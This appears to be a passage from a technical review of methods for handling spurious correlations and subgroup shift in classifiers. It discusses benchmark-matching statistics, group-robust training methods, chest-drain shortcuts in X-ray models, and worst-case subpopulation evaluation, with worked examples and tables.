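A value of zero means that the label is equally common in both sources. Tan and colleagues trained every model at −0.6. Since they also kept the two labels and the two sources equally common, 20% of documents from one source and 80% from the other had the label. They tested the models on a series of mixtures from −1 to +1. At +0.6, the percentages are swapped. All notes about one patient went into the same part of the data, so a model could not succeed by memorizing patients.

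The table shows worst-group accuracy at +0.6 on three datasets. The first two consist of clinical notes, and the third combines two collections of online hate speech.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
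| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| DFR | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| JTT | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |

The two simplest methods did best. Group DRO, which beats ERM by a wide margin on Waterbirds, gained nothing on average, and DFR gained three points. The correlation is weaker here, at 80% instead of Waterbirds' 95%, which may leave less to correct. But ERM's accuracy was only 37% and 51% on two of the datasets, which left plenty of room for improvement.

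These scores are probably not comparable with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Tan and colleagues found that a fixed model's worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with $\log \alpha$ in the test data. Accuracy within each combination of label and source should hardly change, because only the sizes of those groups differ between the test mixtures. The groups they used are therefore more likely to be whole sources or whole classes.

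Because the relationship is linear, a clinic could test a model on several mixtures before using it and estimate how its accuracy would change if the link between source and label weakened or reversed. Accuracy on data like the training data gave little indication of this change. Models that differed only in their random starting point scored similarly on the original mixture but quite differently after the reversal.

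Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two sources and two labels at a time, and trained with the correlation in only one direction. Earlier work found that the direction can affect results. Selection also uses up data, so an attribute with many rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, would soon leave too few examples. Because both sources appear in training, the toolkit can simulate a change in the patients a known clinic sends, but not the arrival of a new clinic.

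## Can one tell which benchmark resembles a given real problem?

One can tell only roughly which benchmark resembles a given real problem. Bell and colleagues propose a statistic, K, for matching a new dataset to the most similar benchmark, so that users can choose the method that did best on that benchmark. In their tests on eight datasets, this usually beat choosing the method with the best average score, but the gains were about two points or less. Other researchers have trained a program to choose the method, or checked whether relying on shortcuts lowers performance at all under a benchmark's shift.

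### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues first check that ERM fails on a benchmark, meaning that its accuracy differs widely between groups. Otherwise, there is no worst group for a better method to help, and the benchmark isn't worth matching to. They measure this difference by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.

A benchmark must also show clear differences between methods. If they all reach nearly the same worst-group accuracy, their ranking is mostly noise. The measure of these differences here is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

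The last requirement is convergent validity, which means that benchmarks should agree on which methods work best when they measure similar things and disagree when they don't. Bell and colleagues use the difference in K between two benchmarks to judge how similar they are. For each benchmark, they calculate how strongly its scores correlate with those on every other benchmark, and how quickly that correlation falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall means higher convergent validity.

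### What K measures

The usual measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between attribute and label, which depends only on how often they occur together. Bell and colleagues argue that it also matters how easily the network can detect the attribute and how hard the real task is for it. For example, a network given only greyscale images cannot use colour as a shortcut, however closely colour matches the label.

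K compares two copies of the same network. One trains with ERM. The other trains with reweighting, so that small groups count as much as large ones and the shortcut no longer pays. K is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels of the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

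Here $X_{\text{WG}}$ are the worst group's test examples, $Y_{\text{WG}}$ their correct labels, $M_{\text{RW}}$ the reweighted network and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ the ordinary one.

Take an invented worst group of four photographs of waterbirds on land. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to "waterbird".

| Photograph | ERM | Reweighted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
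| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

The four ratios multiply to 75, and the natural logarithm of 75 is 4.32. Dividing by four gives a K of 1.08 per photograph. The published values are presumably averages like this one, because a total over the hundreds of photographs in Waterbirds' worst group would normally be far larger than the reported 1.32.

On that reading, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that ERM does. For CelebA, K is 2.39 and the factor is about 11. K is negative for MultiNLI (−0.15) and NICO++ (−0.47), so reweighting made the network slightly worse on the worst group. A low K doesn't mean that either network performs well on the worst group. If both gave the correct label a probability of 0.3 for every photograph, K would be zero.

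Two datasets that Bell and colleagues built show why mutual information is not enough. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, whose photographs come from Asia or Europe, both have the same group sizes as Waterbirds and therefore the same mutual information. But Citybirds has a K of 1.32, while Animals vs. Plants has only 0.22, because a network can hardly tell which continent a plant is on. A simple classifier trained to guess the continent from a pretrained network's features did no better than chance. The two measures can also rank datasets in opposite orders. CelebA has much lower mutual information than Waterbirds but a higher K.

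Bell and colleagues also altered the images to check whether K responded as it should. Strengthening the link between attribute and label raised K on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K because the noise hid the shortcut, and plain grey backgrounds had the same effect as complete noise. When birds and backgrounds were unrelated to begin with, background noise did not lower K. Noise over the birds raised K, since the background became more useful as the birds became harder to recognise.

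K also stayed highly correlated with its original values when they replaced reweighting with Group DRO (0.97) and when they changed the learning rate or batch size (above 0.9).

These checks show that K responds to spurious correlations, but not that it responds only to them. Two datasets can have the same K for different reasons. CheXpert's K of 1.35 is almost the same as Waterbirds', although CheXpert's race and gender attributes carry very little information about the label. About 90% of CheXpert's images belong to one class, and reweighting by group also evens out the classes, so its K probably reflects class imbalance more than any shortcut.

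### Which benchmarks fail?

| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
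| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI pass the first two but fail on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues count the other benchmarks as valid, including NICO++, on which ERM's accuracy has a spread of 11.14 points across groups. Some verdicts are close. For example, the methods' scores are almost as tightly bunched on MetaShift, which passes, as on ImageNetBG, which fails.

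Animals vs. Plants failed, which is reassuring because Bell and colleagues designed it to have no usable shortcut. The result for MultiNLI is less reliable. Bell and colleagues calculated K with BERT, a language model, for text and with ResNet-50 for images, and they warn against comparing K between the two. But CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, so MultiNLI's convergent validity must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks. The same problem affects CivilComments, which passed.

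The test is also partly circular, since a benchmark can fail either because it is poor or because K describes it badly. Each score comes from a line fitted to at most about ten points.

CelebA passes every test and has the highest K, but Bell and colleagues firmly oppose using it for benchmarking because of its gender labels.

### The recipe and its results

The recipe is to compute K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. Bell and colleagues tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset, and then tried it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs grouped by region.

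They compared it with two simpler rules. One averaged over all benchmarks and always picked Group DRO, and the other averaged over only the valid ones and always picked resampling. The table shows the worst-group accuracy each rule achieved.

| New dataset | Closest valid benchmark | Its best method | Closest benchmark | Average of valid benchmarks | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
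| CelebA | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.41% | 85.37% | 87.22% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 73.95% | 74.21% | 71.82% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52% | 88.16% | 89.46% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09% | 70.99% | 70.83% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.31% | 80.00% | 75.90% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.56% | 35.56% | 33.33% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.68% | 85.57% | 84.79% |
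| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.25% | 58.81% | 58.65% |

The closest benchmark beat the average of all benchmarks on six of eight datasets, and by 0.35 points on average across all eight. Compared with the average of valid benchmarks, it did better on five datasets, the same on one and worse on two. But it was about half a point worse on average, because it trailed by 7.7 points on MetaShift.

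Differences this small do not support the recipe. If it were no better than averaging over all benchmarks, it would win at least six times out of eight about 14% of the time. The accuracies also seem to depend on very few images. The NICO++ scores of 33.33% and 35.56% equal 15/45 and 16/45, which would fit a worst group of 15 images tested in three training runs. If so, the recipe beat Group DRO on NICO++ by one correct answer in 45. On Dollar Street, the only dataset in the table outside the set of benchmarks, the recipe's advantage was 0.6 points over one rule and 0.4 over the other.

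The loss on MetaShift was large because no valid benchmark had a similar K. MetaShift's K is 0.18. Animals vs. Plants was close, at 0.22, but Bell and colleagues had ruled it out as invalid. The nearest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, at 0.80, and its tinted digits were a poor guide to MetaShift's cats and dogs. NICO++ was almost as near, with a K below MetaShift's.

Waterbirds and Citybirds are nearly copies of each other and have the same K. Few people with a new dataset will find such a close match. Yet the best method on Waterbirds did worse than Group DRO on Citybirds.

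The advice to leave invalid benchmarks out of the average has slightly better support. Resampling beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, and by 0.7 points on average. The two methods almost tied on the ninth dataset, CivilComments. More than half of the 0.7-point average also comes from MetaShift.

K would have other limits even if the results were stronger. Because K depends on the network, anyone using a different one would have to recompute it for every benchmark. Only seven image benchmarks and one text benchmark, CivilComments, passed the tests, so CivilComments is always the "closest" benchmark for text. K also requires group labels for both training and testing, and it became less reliable when Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of them. Someone who has those labels could instead train four or five simple methods on the new dataset and compare their worst-group accuracy on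 held-out data. That takes more computing than the two networks K needs, but it measures performance on the problem itself.

### What Dollar Street's low K implies

Bell and colleagues' most useful finding about Dollar Street may be its K rather than the choice of method. The valid benchmark with the closest K was NICO++ (−0.47), not MetaShift (0.18), so Dollar Street's K must be below about −0.15, the midpoint between the two. Reweighting by region and object therefore made the network no better on the worst group, and probably a little worse.

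This suggests that the accuracy gap between regions is not mainly due to a spurious correlation between region and object. Bell and colleagues therefore ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are a sensible way to reduce the Western bias of image classifiers. Their results give some reason for doubt, since the three methods in the table differ by only 0.6 points. Stoves can look quite different from one country to another, and a network trained on few pictures of one kind needs more of them. FMoW's satellite images pose a similar problem, because the contents of the African group seem to have changed and Group DRO did not help.

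A low K does not rule out shortcuts, however, because K covers only the labelled attribute. If a network recognises stoves by the tiled walls behind them, it will fail in kitchens without tiles, and balancing the data by region may help little.

### Training a program to choose

*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) also chooses a method by its past performance on similar data, but it uses a trained selector instead of searching for the single closest benchmark. The selector picks one of five methods: ERM, Group DRO, repeating examples from small groups, discarding examples from large groups, or logit adjustment, which makes the network leave a wider margin for small groups.

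They created hundreds of small datasets by resampling CelebA, varying their size and the balance of classes and attributes. They trained all five methods on each dataset and recorded which did well, then trained the selector to predict these results from a short description of the dataset. Like K, one item in the description concerns how easily a network can pick up the attribute. It compares how tightly images cluster by attribute and by class in a pretrained network's features. Using the selector on a new dataset therefore requires no training run, while computing K requires two.

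The table shows average worst-group error (lower is better) on new tasks made from CelebA and MetaShift, using features from ResNet-18, a small image network.

| Choice of method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 43.1% |
| Always discarding examples | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Trained selector | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The gains over always discarding examples are one or two points, similar to those from Bell and colleagues' recipe. These gains are better supported, though, because they are averages over more than a hundred tasks and vary by only about 0.3 points between runs. A selector trained on CivilComments also worked on tasks made from MultiNLI, where its error was 58.3%, compared with 63.6% for the method that had been best on average.

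Jiang and Teney also replaced their trained selector with one that looks up the most similar past datasets. The lookup chose a method within five points of the best for 39% of the CelebA tasks, compared with 75% for the trained selector. The lookup's average error was 49.3%, barely better than always discarding examples. This suggests that finding a similar dataset is a weak way to choose a method, but it is not a test of K, because the lookup used Jiang and Teney's own description of each dataset.

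A simple decision tree did almost as well as the trained selector, and its rules are readable. It tends to select discarding examples when the shift is severe and the dataset is not too small, logit adjustment when the shift is large and data are scarce, and ERM or repeating examples when the shift is mild. Group DRO is more useful when data are plentiful and the shift is fairly large.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with two classes, two attribute values and test sets with equally sized groups. Most of the tasks are resampled versions of existing benchmarks, in which only the group proportions shift. The selector has not been tested on data from a new hospital, where the data within each group also change.

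### Benchmarks that do not penalise shortcuts

On many benchmarks that test models on data from new sources, the models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are also more accurate on the shifted data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because plotting the two accuracies for each model produces a rising line. Some researchers take it as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude instead that these benchmarks cannot test robustness to spurious correlations, because they lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful.

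Suppose that backgrounds match the birds in 95% of the training photographs. If they still match in 80% of the new ones, using the background along with the bird can improve a model's accuracy on both sets, and the two accuracies rise together. If they match in only 5%, using the background raises accuracy on the old data but lowers it on the new, so the two no longer rise together. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives a more general condition for this: the spurious correlation has to reverse in the new data or become weak enough compared with the noise.

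Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they checked still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, says the datasets came from WILDS and DomainBed, another collection of benchmarks. It recommends choosing benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line and, like Bell and colleagues, warns against averaging results across datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding better benchmarks by looking for events that change the data abruptly, such as a pandemic.

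"Misspecified" is too strong a word for some uses of these benchmarks. Accuracy on the line would help a hospital choosing a model for a new site, because the hospital could simply take the most accurate one. The criticism applies to using such a benchmark to compare methods for removing shortcuts. It also gives anyone matching a benchmark to a real problem a reason to ask whether the correlation is likely to weaken or reverse where the model will be used, which K does not measure.

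### Reversals inside a benchmark

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on some of the examples in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for such examples. They then confirmed the pattern on models not used in the search. The table shows the largest set of examples they found for which the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the set was about −0.3 or lower.

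| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
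| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models were trained on images from four archives, including CheXpert, and the shifted data were MIMIC-CXR's images from Boston. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the Boston images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

Both can be true if the models differ much more on the remaining images. Suppose model B has higher ordinary accuracy than model A. On the selected 77% of the new images, A scores 60% and B 58%, while on the other 23%, A scores 50% and B 80%. B is then about five points better overall but worse on the selected images. Its disadvantage there is only two points, and the correlation doesn't measure that size, so a strongly negative correlation can accompany a small loss.

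The reversed subsets are not just collections of difficult or mislabelled images, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. It stayed positive on random selections. It is much less clear what the images in a subset have in common. The selected X-rays differ only modestly from the full set: 39% show no disease, compared with 38%, and 68% have a label for other pleural conditions, compared with 61%. Salaudeen and colleagues also used AI models to describe the image subsets, but the results were poor. For example, one description of the PACS subset, which consists of sketches, was "extreme weather conditions".

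The search selects examples by how models perform on them, so a hospital could not tell in advance which of its own patients belong to such a subset. The method is still a useful check on a benchmark, and unlike K it needs no group labels. It requires hundreds or thousands of trained models, but Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so that others need not repeat the work.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes Harmony, a measure for language-model benchmarks that needs neither group labels nor specially trained models. Harmony sorts a benchmark's questions into clusters on which a model behaves similarly, then measures how evenly the model performs across them. Where performance was uneven, as on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, removing questions from overrepresented clusters often changed the overall score significantly. Harmony can show that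 a benchmark's average score misrepresents its contents, but it doesn't compare those contents with any other problem.

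## What happens when subgroup labels are missing, coarse or wrong?

Balancing a dataset by one attribute does little good if the model relies on another. Training the chest X-ray models on equal numbers of men and women did not close the performance gap between the sexes, mainly because the models relied on chest drains to detect one disease and perhaps on ECG wires to detect another.

### How researchers found the drains

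Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias…?*, trained models on data with no women, half women or only women, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. In the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the models recognised a collapsed lung better in men, even after training only on women. In CheXpert, the models did better on women. A difference in anatomy should have the same effect in both archives. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so Weng and colleagues also cropped off the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained.

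Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for the cause with slice discovery, which finds kinds of image a model handles badly without anyone naming them first. They clustered images by the model's internal features, separately for ill and healthy patients, and compared the clusters where its predictions were best and worst. These clusters differed in how many patients had chest drains. A drain is the standard treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. The model was also more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

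Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

This would explain why the gap reversed between the archives. In NIH, the drain is a useful cue to the diagnosis for more of the ill men, while in CheXpert it is a misleading cue for more of the men whose lungs are fine.

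To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common among the men and women in the test data. The difference between the sexes, which had been highly significant (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that the gap was zero, but drains evidently account for much of it.

The evidence on ECG wires is weaker. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Olesen and colleagues labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without the disease, wires appeared in 95% of the labelled images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, wires appeared in 50% and 99%, respectively. One would expect this pattern if the model treated wires as a sign of disease, but Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the balancing test for wires.

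The chest-drain shortcut still appears in recent models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large networks pretrained on medical images, with only a new last layer trained for the task. Most classified small lung collapses well when a chest drain was visible, but none did better than chance when no drain was visible.

### Why balancing by sex leaves the gap

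Alloula and colleagues turned the chest X-ray case into a controlled experiment in which a shortcut matches the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each ill, and some visible marker as the shortcut:

| | Marker matches diagnosis | Marker misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 950 | 50 |
| Women | 800 | 200 |

A model that uses only the marker is right for 95% of the men and 80% of the women. There are already as many women as men, so balancing by sex changes nothing.

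Giving one sex more weight does not help either. If men have weight $w$ and women $1-w$, the marker matches the diagnosis in a share

$$0.95\,w + 0.80\,(1-w)$$

of the weighted data, which is never below 80%. The marker remains a good guide for any choice of $w$, so the model has little reason to learn anything else. Balancing the four combinations of marker and diagnosis is different. The marker then matches the diagnosis exactly half the time, and is useless.

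### Which groupings helped

Alloula and colleagues tested this on four datasets, selecting or altering examples to produce the 95% and 80% correlations:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Second attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | "Male" label | Smiling | 12,500 |
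| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the test data, neither the shortcut nor the second attribute had any link with the class.

The study compared ERM with four methods: Group DRO, resampling, DomainInd, which trains a separate last layer for each group, and CFair, which tries to learn features that look the same in every group. It tested 15 groupings with Group DRO and resampling and 12 with DomainInd and CFair, and trained 306 models in total.

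The table shows results for Group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets. Accuracy is for the value of the second attribute on which the model did worse, such as the sex with the lower accuracy in CheXpert.

| Grouping | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut alone | 69.6% | 7.4 |
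| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and class | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Whether the shortcut matches the class | 77.2% | 4.0 |
| Shortcut, class and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by sex in response to a gap between the sexes would have worked no better than grouping at random. Grouping by shortcut and class halved the average ERM gap, even without the second attribute. Grouping by the shortcut alone did not help these two methods because the shortcut still predicted the class within each group. But it was the best grouping for DomainInd, which raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on CheXpert by 0.07. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

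Most of the average gap comes from the coloured digits, where ERM had a gap of 19.4 points, compared with 5.2 points on CheXpert and less than one point on CelebA and CivilComments. The evidence about overall performance is broader, since groupings based on shortcut and class improved it on all four datasets, in some cases by more than 0.10 in AUROC.

Grouping by the second attribute lowered AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in four others and don't account for the remaining two. They conclude that it may be better not to use these methods when the cause of a gap is unknown. The harm was usually small, though. In the table, the wrong groupings lower accuracy by about one point, less than the variation of about two points between runs. The largest loss, 0.14 in AUROC, came from CFair on the digits. The evidence that wrong groups don't help is stronger than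 the evidence that they make a model worse.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) distinguishes cases where none, some or all of the subgroups that matter in deployment are known. It finds that group-based methods can be the better choice when all are known.

### Noisy labels and finer groups

Wrong group labels did surprisingly little damage. Alloula and colleagues randomly corrupted between 1% and 50% of the group labels and left the class labels unchanged. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still beat ERM. With half the group labels wrong, the lower accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for ERM and 77.9% with clean labels. Even a little noise could make DomainInd worse.

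Real labelling errors are rarely random. If an annotator misses drains that are small or at the edge of an image, the errors all affect the same kind of patient. The experiment gives no reason to think such errors are harmless.

Using finer groups made no significant difference, whether by splitting each group in two at random or by replacing "mentions gender" in CivilComments with separate groups for male and other genders. Alloula and colleagues suggest that finer groups are unlikely to hurt and may help when nobody knows which attribute matters. That advice applies when there are only a few groups. With the 360 groups of NICO++, group labels made DFR much worse.

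### Measuring how far a grouping can go

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data. Class, shortcut and second attribute have two values each, which makes eight combinations. In the test data, each combination has a share of 1/8. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

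$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{test}} \,\|\, P_{\text{weighted}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \log \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its values match this one.)

In the X-ray example, the training data have a divergence of 0.527 before any balancing. The most common combinations each have a share of 0.2375 and the rarest 0.0125. Balancing by sex changes neither the shares nor the divergence. Balancing by shortcut and class lowers the divergence to 0.113, but not to zero, because 80% of the patients with a misleading marker are still women. Balancing all eight combinations brings it to zero.

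Lower divergence went with better test performance, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because, apart from the noisy versions, the groupings produce only three different divergence values. The correlations therefore mostly reflect the difference between groupings that combine shortcut and class and those that do not. The calculation also requires knowing the shortcut and its frequency in the test data, and a hospital that knew both would have little need for the calculation when choosing its groups.

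### Choosing a model without group labels

JTT and several other methods need no group labels for training, but researchers still have to choose their settings using validation data. If a shortcut works as well on that data as in training, average accuracy favours models that use it. Researchers therefore choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data.

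JTT can lose its advantage over ERM when there are no subgroup labels to guide the choice of its settings. When Alloula and colleagues chose those settings by overall validation accuracy, JTT did not clearly beat ERM on any dataset except the digits. On CheXpert, its AUROC was 0.734, compared with 0.740 for ERM. Choosing the settings using groups defined by shortcut and class raised JTT's AUROC to 0.791, but dividing those groups further by sex lowered it to 0.682. Even a sensible grouping can therefore lead to a bad choice of model when the validation groups are small.

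Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only class labels. They used different validation measures to decide when to stop training models on six of SubpopBench's datasets. They then compared each stopping point with an oracle, the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points lower worst-group accuracy was with each measure than with the oracle.

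| Stop when this is highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where it is lowest, lost only 1.8 points on average, while overall accuracy lost 15.0. This result is one of SubpopBench's most useful because class labels are nearly always available.

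Worst-class accuracy works best when the main problem is class imbalance, as in CheXpert, because it is low for a model that favours the common class. It is less sensitive to errors on a small group within a class. Men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. If a model recognises 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, its accuracy on the blond class is about 87%. Raising the figure for men to 90% would increase the class accuracy by only three points.

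Other substitutes for group labels can fail badly. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a rule for choosing a training setting without group labels. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than in matched runs that continued training without the method, but worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower. The paper concludes that anyone who cares about the worst group needs group labels or a well-justified proxy for them.

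*ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that, even with subgroup labels, choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy is unreliable when validation data are scarce. In one experiment with many groups in *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), choosing by overall accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. Choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better.

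### Inferring the groups

Another option is to guess the groups from a model's mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* does this with a tree-shaped classifier. The first model splits the training examples of each class into those it gets right ("easy") and those it gets wrong ("hard"). The next model learns to tell these two branches apart, and the process can repeat.

The method assumes that the first model mostly follows the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut matches the class in a share $\rho$ of the data, and the model departs from the shortcut in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. Among its mistakes, the share of examples whose shortcut misleads is

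$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With Waterbirds' $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. It falls to 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 17% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The inferred groups are therefore most accurate when the model relies almost entirely on the shortcut, which is most likely when the shortcut is as obvious as the one in Waterbirds.

The hard branches caught 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, a hard branch caught only 47% of the benign lesions without coloured patches. A hard branch can also catch most of a small group and still contain more examples from a larger one. The branch that caught 73% of blond men also took in 26% of blond women, who outnumber blond men in training by more than 16 to one. If the same rates held in training, that branch would contain almost six times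 as many blond women as blond men. The paper acknowledges that a large group can swamp a small one in this way.

The table compares the tree with two other methods that use no group labels. GEORGE clusters a network's features, and ExMap clusters maps of the image regions the network relied on. The first two columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows AUROC on skin lesion images without patches.

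| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.922 |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | 0.912 |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | 0.923 |
| Classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 0.924 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 0.923 |

Methods that infer groups perform nearly as well as those given real group labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, and ExMap beats Group DRO on Waterbirds. On ISIC, the one dataset here whose shortcut arose in clinical practice, no method improves on ERM by more than 0.002. Real group labels did not help there either, so the lack of improvement may be due less to poorly inferred groups than to the patches having little effect on this score.

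Shen and colleagues found that inferred groups can be quite inaccurate without hurting performance much, as long as worst-group loss on the validation data guides the training. Someone still has to add group labels to the validation data.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Evaluation can also do without fixed groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model does on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The user chooses a set of attributes $Z$, which may include continuous ones such as age. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for examples with attributes $Z$, the measure is

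$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\mu(Z)]$$

where $Q$ ranges over all subpopulations of at least that size. This equals the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data.

Here is an invented example with two attributes, age and sex:

| Patients | Share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40% | 0.2 |
| Younger women | 40% | 0.3 |
| Older men | 15% | 0.6 |
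| Older women | 5% | 1.4 |

The average loss is 0.36. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst subpopulation is the older women, with a loss of 1.4. For $\alpha = 20\%$, it is all the older patients, with a loss of 0.8. Conversely, if 0.8 is the highest acceptable loss, the model is good enough for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of patients.

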